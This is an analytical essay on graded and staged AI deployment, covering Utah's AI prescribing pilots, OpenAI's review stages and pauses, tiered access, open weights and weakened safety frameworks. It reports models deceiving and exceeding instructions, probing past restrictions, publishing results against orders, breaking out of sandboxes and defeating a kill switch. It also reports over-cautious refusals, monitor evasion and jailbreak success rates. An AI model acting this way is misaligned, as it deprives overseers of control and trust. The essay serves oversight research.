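Accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that two physicians approve each of the first 100 prescriptions and that the later sample is 10% a month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second group at roughly 500 more patients, which would lower the limit to 0.5%. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

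A limit of 0.6% could still mean six serious errors among the next 1,000 patients. That may be acceptable for skin creams, but it would not be for a system that prescribed chemotherapy, even with an identical record. The permission therefore depends more on the short list of mild treatments than on the 500 cases, and an engineer can check directly that the software cannot prescribe anything else.

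During the first 100 cases, a lack of adverse events is evidence about the AI and the doctors together, because a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it does harm. To learn about the AI alone, the state has to count the prescriptions that doctors reject. The 100 cases also give only a rough measure of agreement. An AI whose recommendations doctors accept 93% of the time would still have about a 29% chance of having at least 95 accepted.

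Some errors would not appear during the two supervised stages, which ABC News reports will last at least four and eight weeks. If the AI treated an early skin cancer as a spot, the mistake might go unnoticed for months. Once doctors check only a tenth of cases, plus every reported side effect, they will miss about nine in ten of the errors that patients do not notice. Suppose they check 500 of 5,000 prescriptions at random and find nothing wrong. The upper limit on the error rate is again 0.6%, but this time that could mean 30 serious errors among the 5,000 patients.

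An older pilot in Utah, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, gives some idea of how such figures compare with results after launch. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI's recommendations matched those of doctors in over 99% of cases before the launch. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. The two figures are not directly comparable, because doctors in the pilot could ask for more information, which a second doctor often thought unnecessary. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

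In the same five months, reviewers thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. A founder of the company said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might well help patients, but the cases doctors had already reviewed would then be evidence about an earlier, more cautious version. A change control plan would set in advance how far the company could tune the system and which tests the company would have to repeat.

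The state has moved slowly so far. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, with a doctor approving every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months in, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The board, which had learned of the pilot only after it was live, wanted it suspended. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

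In November 2026 Utah published a draft bill that would grade medical AI by when a clinician steps in. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a clinician to judge the specific output for the specific patient before it arrives. Clinicians who checked only a sample, checked afterwards, or had too many cases to judge each properly would not meet this standard. By that definition Nolla's AI would have no meaningful review after its hundredth patient. It could continue only under a temporary agreement like the present one, and the company would face malpractice claims as a doctor does. The draft seems right to separate review beforehand from review afterwards, because the state can learn how often the AI is wrong by reviewing a sample afterwards, but this does not protect the patients who received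 the wrong prescriptions.

### A function to grade

All these regulators begin with a defined function in a defined setting. Engineers can assign Level A to a cockpit display because they know what the display is for and what happens if it is wrong. A general-purpose language model has no fixed set of functions. The same model may suggest a recipe, write code for a hospital and look for flaws in a bank's software, often in ways its developer never planned.

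In aviation, software that serves several functions is assigned the level of the most critical one, unless engineers separate the parts so that a fault in one cannot affect another. Nobody can divide a language model's weights in this way. If one possible use could lead to a catastrophe, the rule would put the whole model at the highest level, and every deployment would again have to meet a single high standard.

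The tests do not suit neural networks either. A network's code has few "if this and that" decisions, and almost every input runs through nearly all of it, so a developer could exercise all the code with a handful of questions and learn very little. No one can trace an individual weight to a requirement, as DO-178C expects engineers to do for each part of a Level A program.

Aviation regulators are keeping machine learning within narrow limits. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use, and proposes to start with low-risk applications. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed proposal in November 2025. It covers systems that assist or work alongside a human, and leaves more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning for later.

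EASA's approach replaces part of the usual checking of code with what it calls learning assurance. For a camera system that finds the runway during an approach, the developer first states the conditions it must handle, such as daylight, paved runways, a range of distances and a minimum visibility. The developer then shows that the training and test images cover those conditions, estimates how well the results will hold for new images, freezes the model, and checks that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. Another program checks for images outside the stated conditions, so the pilots know when to stop relying on the system.

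Each step depends on the stated conditions, and nobody can state comparable conditions for everything people might type into a chat model. A company that builds a narrow product around such a model can come much closer. Nolla can list its patients, its treatments and the ways they might cause harm, but the developer of the underlying model would have to do the same for everyone else who uses it.

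## Whether limits on access have held for AI models

AI developers cannot list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, but they can limit who uses it, what it can reach and which requests it answers. It is reasonable to approve a narrow use on weaker evidence only if those limits hold, and to widen access later only if the developer has learned something from the narrow use. Much of the recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which stopped several stages partway through in 2026 and explained why.

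### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At first it published only a version with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Before the November release, researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the models' writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version 6.72, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little risk.

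The delay taught OpenAI something, but the limit on access was weak. OpenAI published model weights at each step, so it could not undo a release or see what people did with the models. In November it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but it had few ways of finding any. Two graduate students at Brown University had published their own model of the same size in August, so by then OpenAI was withholding something that others could make.

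### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI does not publish the weights of its most capable models today, so it can monitor a stage of deployment and reverse it. Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees use the model for ordinary work, and another before the public uses it. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

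| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | What OpenAI checks before the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | A sealed environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the model behaves as intended, and whether monitors would notice if it did not |
| Staff use | The internet, Slack messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Further safety tests, alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |
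| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspected abuse | Release is the last stage |

Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI does not think developers can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so isolation matters most during research. In the later stages the model needs access to real systems to be useful, and OpenAI relies more on its alignment. The model has had more safety training by then, but the argument for giving it access still relies less on isolation, which engineers can inspect, and more on the model's disposition, which they can only sample.

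The tests before staff use are designed with this in mind. Some look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. These records should look less like a test than an invented dilemma does. OpenAI also measures how easy a model is to monitor. Cheating is easier to catch when the model writes down that it intends to cheat.

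Everyone who decides on safeguards for OpenAI's models works for the company or sits on its board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may accept or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's view that demanding stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence to proceed, though OpenAI has not quantified that confidence.

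### The evidence for releasing Astra

Astra was the first model to reach Critical, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. The framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a goal.

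On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI treated doubt about a dangerous ability as a reason for more protection, as a graded scheme should when evidence is missing.

Confirming the rating took about three more weeks. Astra scored 100% on a public set of exercises, but it might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. It also asked experts to try the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical. In the same announcement, it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for the model to be released.

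One piece of evidence for that judgement was that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, looks for abuse spread across several conversations, and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts that seem risky.

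OpenAI also built simulated tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. With its usual protections removed, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The announcement does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot calculate how high Astra's true rate might be. OpenAI had also focused on respect for security restrictions when it trained Astra. Kutasov and colleagues found that good results on cases close to a model's training are weaker evidence about other cases.

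InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, according to the system card, Astra had become substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI was relying on extra chain-of-thought monitoring to catch unauthorised actions after release. This monitoring may still have been good enough, but a safety case that cited it would need new evidence of how much of Astra's misconduct it catches.

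OpenAI gave different users different levels of access to Astra. Ordinary customers got a version whose safeguards, the company warned, would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would have the most advanced cybersecurity features at first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. Before any of these releases, OpenAI had strengthened the model's refusals and added monitoring that could stop a customer's task partway through. But it did not name any test result that was required before Daybreak Blue members got access. Without such a condition, a company can widen access simply because time has passed and it has noticed nothing alarming.

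### A successor that failed

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra four weeks after describing the previous version as its most aligned model to date. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected it to be much better at working without human help.

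The cancellation is the best evidence that OpenAI's last review can end in rejection. It also shows that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, even when the two share a name and appear a month apart. A regulator would therefore have been wrong to approve "Astra" as a product line in early September.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks a private company should not be responsible for it. The objection has merit because other executives could have looked at the same test results and released the model, and an outsider cannot tell from the framework how much deception is too much.

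### The pauses of August and September

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI also immediately halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It let them resume one by one as they met new requirements. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a further measure, and the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements for it were in place.

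Before the break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly staff use of frontier models and large training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Fortune (2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in a week after it happened. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Matching effort to risk is the central idea of graded assurance, and it failed here because OpenAI had misjudged where the risk was.

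The models involved were also running with reduced safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in. For this kind of harm, the research stage was therefore more dangerous than the public one. A sealed environment that holds an unfinished model with its protections switched off may need the most demanding safety case.

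By 20 September OpenAI was much quicker to notice trouble. A research model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞. The work continued for another two and a half hours. Under rules OpenAI had published in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, they missed the deadline by a wide margin. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

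OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and frontier models also stop if that system becomes unavailable. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to decide to give the instruction. Even so, OpenAI learned from a failure and cut the time to detect a breach from a week to 15 minutes, which is a real improvement.

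The same history makes it hard to assume that research use is contained. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, the company's AI agents escaped testing environments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which models under evaluation gained access to real organisations. Even if many of these incidents were trivial, a developer that asks for permission to study a model in a sealed environment should now have to argue that the environment will contain the model, and say what happens if it doesn't.

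### What limited staff use revealed

The clearest case of a developer learning from a stage of limited access comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company let some employees use, under monitoring, a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. The model soon behaved in ways that the usual pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models mostly stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. It sometimes took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

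OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

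This is how staged access is supposed to work. Tests alone probably would not have taught OpenAI the same things, because existing tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods. The evidence that the repair succeeded is weaker, because OpenAI replayed only a small set of situations it already knew about, and the model does not always attempt the same thing again when a situation is replayed.

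OpenAI also applied the lesson too narrowly. Judging by the dates, it had already seen that persistent models look for ways around restrictions by the time its models broke into Hugging Face in early July. It had added monitoring where staff used the long-running model, but not yet to all research work. When a developer finds that an assumption is wrong at one stage, it needs to check which other stages depend on it.

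One of the early failures shows that even limited use can have irreversible consequences. OpenAI had told the model, which was working on a public research challenge, to share its results only within the company, but the model published them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea, and several later record-setting entries credit it. The leak did no harm and probably helped the other researchers. If the model had published something dangerous, withdrawing staff access an hour later would have made no difference.

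A commentator in the newsletter thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing and for describing the problem in detail, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer. A model that keeps trying to get around its instructions may get better at it as the monitors improve. This is a persuasive reason to limit how far access widens, but it does not count against a small, closely watched trial meant to find out whether the model behaves this way.

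Use of these models by a company's own staff is already deployment, because sabotage does not require outside customers. For most other products, a company can treat staff use as a kind of testing. Regulators of other dangerous materials also impose controls before any sale. For example, an American laboratory must register before it may hold anthrax, and the people who handle it must pass an FBI security check.

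### Access for approved defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic give some customers access to model capabilities that they withhold from others. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reports that OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into two tiers in August 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names the tiers Blue and Red and describes a model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that readily complies with requests for authorised research into security flaws.

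A stronger model followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. According to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an organisation must belong to Daybreak Red and get separate approval for this model, and its staff must log in with multi-factor authentication. The remaining Red members are to get access later.

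Anthropic makes Claude Fable more widely available than Claude Mythos. In version 5.1, the two products differed only in Fable's extra classifiers.

| | Who gets it | What separates it from the more restricted version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Astra, ordinary access | Customers in general | More refusals and interruptions when work resembles a cyberattack |
| OpenAI's Astra, advanced cybersecurity work | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model with further conditions |
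| OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | Approved customers, then the rest of Daybreak Red | No more restricted version announced |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | Customers in general | Added classifiers |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | Customers on separate terms | No more restricted version announced |

When two tiers share a model, the boundary between them is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which shows that such software can fail for a long time before anyone notices. The tiers also protect better against misuse than against misconduct by the model itself. If Fable 5.1 had a hidden tendency to deceive, Mythos 5.1 would have it too, with fewer filters.

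One advantage of a shared model for a safety case is that evidence of deception in either tier counts against both, so a developer can learn about misalignment from the large public tier as well as the small approved one. The developer learns much less about misuse this way, because criminals using the public version face safeguards that an approved account would not have.

Approval also makes an account worth stealing. Suppose each approved organisation has a one-in-200 chance each year that an outsider takes over an account or an employee misuses one. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 10%. With 1,000 organisations, it is over 99%. Identity checks reduce the risk from stolen passwords but not from an employee with a grudge. The FBI concluded that an army scientist with authorised access sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although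 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

A developer should therefore make a weaker claim about vetting than that approved users are safe. It could claim that misuse will be rare, that it will notice misuse quickly, and that the damage before it closes an account will be tolerable. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for abuse after it happens, and they can combine information from several accounts. This could catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. But such a search would come too late if the first misuse caused a catastrophe, so the most dangerous abilities still need safeguards for approved users.

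OpenAI accepts the remaining risk because defenders have only a brief advantage. Its policy paper on cybersecurity describes a "defender's window" in which they can find and repair flaws before similar attacking abilities become widely available. On this argument, the restriction only has to hold until the repairs are done. This makes giving defenders early access more attractive than keeping the model from everyone, provided that the software's owners install the repairs. But the paper lists underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted for decades, so many flaws may remain unrepaired after the window closes.

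### Government testing before release

In 2024, American government scientists began testing some models before release, under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. An executive order in June 2026 put government testing into a voluntary framework. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test what the Astra model could do.

Outside testing makes it harder for a developer to overlook a dangerous ability, but a company can stay out of a voluntary framework, and the one with the worst results has the strongest reason to do so. Testing before release also comes too late to prevent sabotage while staff are using the model during development. OpenAI's rule for Critical models already requires safeguards to start at that stage.

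Thresholds are the other difficulty. OpenAI's public definition of Critical is fairly detailed, but it depends on a model defeating "many" well-protected systems, and testers could disagree about whether five is many. The definition also sorts models only by ability and does not state how good the safeguards must be before 50 firms, or 50 million people, may use a Critical model. A government framework could support graded permission only if it specified the safeguards required for each level of access.

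The government might decide case by case who gets access to a model. AInauten, a German newsletter, relays a report that the Trump administration pressed OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of close partners. According to the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that officials would clear each preview customer individually. OpenAI could then release the model more widely after a couple of weeks if all went well. If the report is right, the government had control over deployment down to the individual customer. AInauten objects that it is unclear who decides and by which criteria, so safety could become a label for political favour.

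A preview lasting a couple of weeks with a few partners could reveal obvious faults, such as a model often ignoring instructions, but not a harm that occurs once in a million uses, so a clean record supports only a modest expansion. OpenAI has since asked for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. Such institutions would be most useful if they set the conditions for wider access before a preview began, when neither the company nor the officials yet knew which decision they would prefer.

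### Published weights

Every limit described so far depends on the developer keeping control of the model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied and met its conditions. About a week later someone posted the files online, and Meta could not get them back. Vetting sometimes fails, as it did here. If someone steals a password to a hosted model, the company can end that access by cancelling the account, but it cannot stop a copied file from working.

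Safeguards can also be removed cheaply once a model's weights are available. Later that year, researchers showed that they could remove most of the refusals from Meta's next model, Llama 2, for less than $200. A year of safe hosted use is therefore weak evidence that publishing the weights would be safe, because the model had its safeguards during that year and publication removes them.

Developers would get better evidence by imitating the people who might misuse a model's weights. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version did not reach the company's High threshold. This test suits an open release much better than a trial with friendly customers would, because it covers what a hostile user could do without safeguards.

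This evidence will also become outdated, because OpenAI tested what a skilled team could do with the methods and data of 2025, and the files will remain available as methods improve. A developer of a hosted model can repeat its tests every few months and withdraw the model if the results change. After an open release, the developer could still repeat the tests, but if the model had become more dangerous, it could only warn people. The safety case for an open release therefore has to be convincing before the first download and include a margin for future improvements.

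## Whether graded claims become formalities

A developer can write a separate safety case for every stage of access and still treat each one as paperwork. Grades may make this more likely, because a team with doubts about a model can assign a lower grade when it would otherwise have had to reject the model. The team may assume the conclusion and collect evidence that fits it. It may also rate a danger too low at the start, so nobody examines it closely. Once the developer has permission to proceed, it may never finish the work it promised, or it may redefine the scale when a grade would go against its interests.

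### The Nimrod and the assumption of safety

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most likely touched a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash.

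Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the type had flown for 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as a record of what they already knew. Engineers rated the fire hazard around the duct "improbable". BAE presented the work as complete without making clear that it had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified. The ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported approving BAE's work without checking it properly.

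An assessor should give weight to thirty years of flying as evidence. But the RAF added in-flight refuelling in 1982, more than a decade after the first Nimrods entered service, so the years before that were no evidence about a fire that began with refuelling.

The Nimrod's hazards were graded, and the grades seem to have made matters worse. A word like "improbable" looks like the result of an analysis even when it only restates what the analyst already believed. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would focus on what could go wrong. Greenblatt prefers risk reports for much the same reason.

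Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Her argument applies to any safety case, graded or not. Grading might help a little, since an author who can conclude "safe enough for staff use only" has less reason to hide a problem than one who must argue for full release or nothing. But an author who expects "low risk" can fit the evidence to that conclusion as easily as to "safe".

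### The rating of one function on the 737 MAX

On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it had risen too far. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the middle category in the scheme that also sets software levels. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

Because MCAS was rated a major hazard, Boeing did not have to trace in detail how each possible fault could activate it, and it let the function depend on a single sensor. During development, Boeing also made MCAS more powerful, raising the tail surface's maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the rating. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died. American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without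 the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

Engineers cannot analyse every hazard in depth, so they have to rate hazards first. "Major" may have been a reasonable rating for the first, weaker version of MCAS. But a low rating also removes the analysis that could have shown the rating was wrong. A developer should therefore rate a hazard again whenever the design changes, and a regulator could pick a few low-rated hazards at random and order a full analysis of each.

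### The biology rating of Mythos 5.2

Capability thresholds carry the same danger, since a model that stays below a threshold needs fewer safeguards. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for these thresholds would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

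A reader can accept the rating and still distrust the tests. It would be unsafe to test whether a model can help create a new pathogen by letting it try, so developers have to rely on safer tasks and expert opinion. They can set a warning level below the dangerous one, but this helps only if models improve gradually. Suppose the warning level is 60 on some scale and the danger begins at 80. If each new model gains ten points, the developer gets two versions' notice, but if one model jumps from 55 to 85, it gets none. The developer can still withhold that model if the test measures the right skill, but it will not have prepared the security and safeguards the model needs, and staff may already have used it.

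A developer can guard against a rating that is too low by treating a model as dangerous until it can rule the danger out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 the protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar practice and treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The precaution is most valuable at the higher biology threshold, where a mistaken "not crossed" could lead to the most deaths. It is also burdensome, because once tests stop registering improvements, as Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research have, a developer that applied the rule consistently might have to treat every new model as past the threshold.

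### Promised work that never arrives

Drug makers have often been late with the studies they owed after accelerated approval, and AI companies have also failed to keep some promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that did and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that did not. They also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

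Plans for keeping control of a model that resists its developers particularly lack detail. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but did not say how, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". These statements are honest, since nobody yet knows which methods will work. They become a formality if the company keeps widening access as though the research had succeeded.

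### Thresholds that moved

In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. xAI also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" show them unredacted documents. However, xAI had not promised to keep the draft's terms, and it may have chosen the original thresholds badly.

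Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2 and 3 of its framework. Version 2 gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example in its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, while version 3 mentions only "historical rates". Version 3 also lets the company justify a deployment by arguing that the deployment adds little to the risk from competitors.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights, including employees who could get access to systems that handle the weights. No AI company may be able to stop such people at present, and admitting this is better than claiming a protection that does not exist. But a standard does little to constrain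 a launch if the company narrows it a week beforehand.

Each of these changes could reflect something the company had learned. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether a change reflects learning or weakening unless the company publishes its reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog going back to September 2023, so readers can at least see when each revision took effect.

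### What OpenAI and Anthropic loosened and tightened

Both companies have revised their policies in both directions.

| | OpenAI, from its 2023 framework to version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, from version 2.2 (May 2025) to version 3 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loosened | Stopped tracking persuasion. Moved nuclear and radiological risks and autonomous replication to a research list. Dropped a workstream that looked for new kinds of risk | Dropped the commitment to pause alone if it lacked adequate safeguards |
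| Tightened | Made AI self-improvement a category of its own. Required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models rated High for cybersecurity | Promised regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and disclosure of departures from earlier safeguards |
| Conditional on rivals | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Already allowed weaker safeguards if rivals lacked them. Now also makes its commitments to delay depend on rivals |

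Version 2 of the OpenAI framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that tests can measure it. This keeps the thresholds concrete, but a severe danger that nobody can measure yet goes on the research list, where the rules are looser.

Under the same version, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work with Astra for this reason, but it cleared the model for release less than a month later. The framework evidently had some effect, but OpenAI set the standard and decided when it had met it, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the standard was.

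Anthropic's change was more controversial. GovAI explains that the old policy tied each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls the pause commitment a "binary trigger". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

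Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as conditional, and called the change massive. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

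The text partly supports Karnofsky. Version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. But few readers would have inferred from that clause that Anthropic might drop the pause commitment itself.

Since then Anthropic has voluntarily delayed some of its own work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November the company announced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Outsiders cannot rely on a company being more cautious than its policy requires if it may abandon that caution at any time.

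### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the commitments in companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

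| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
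| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

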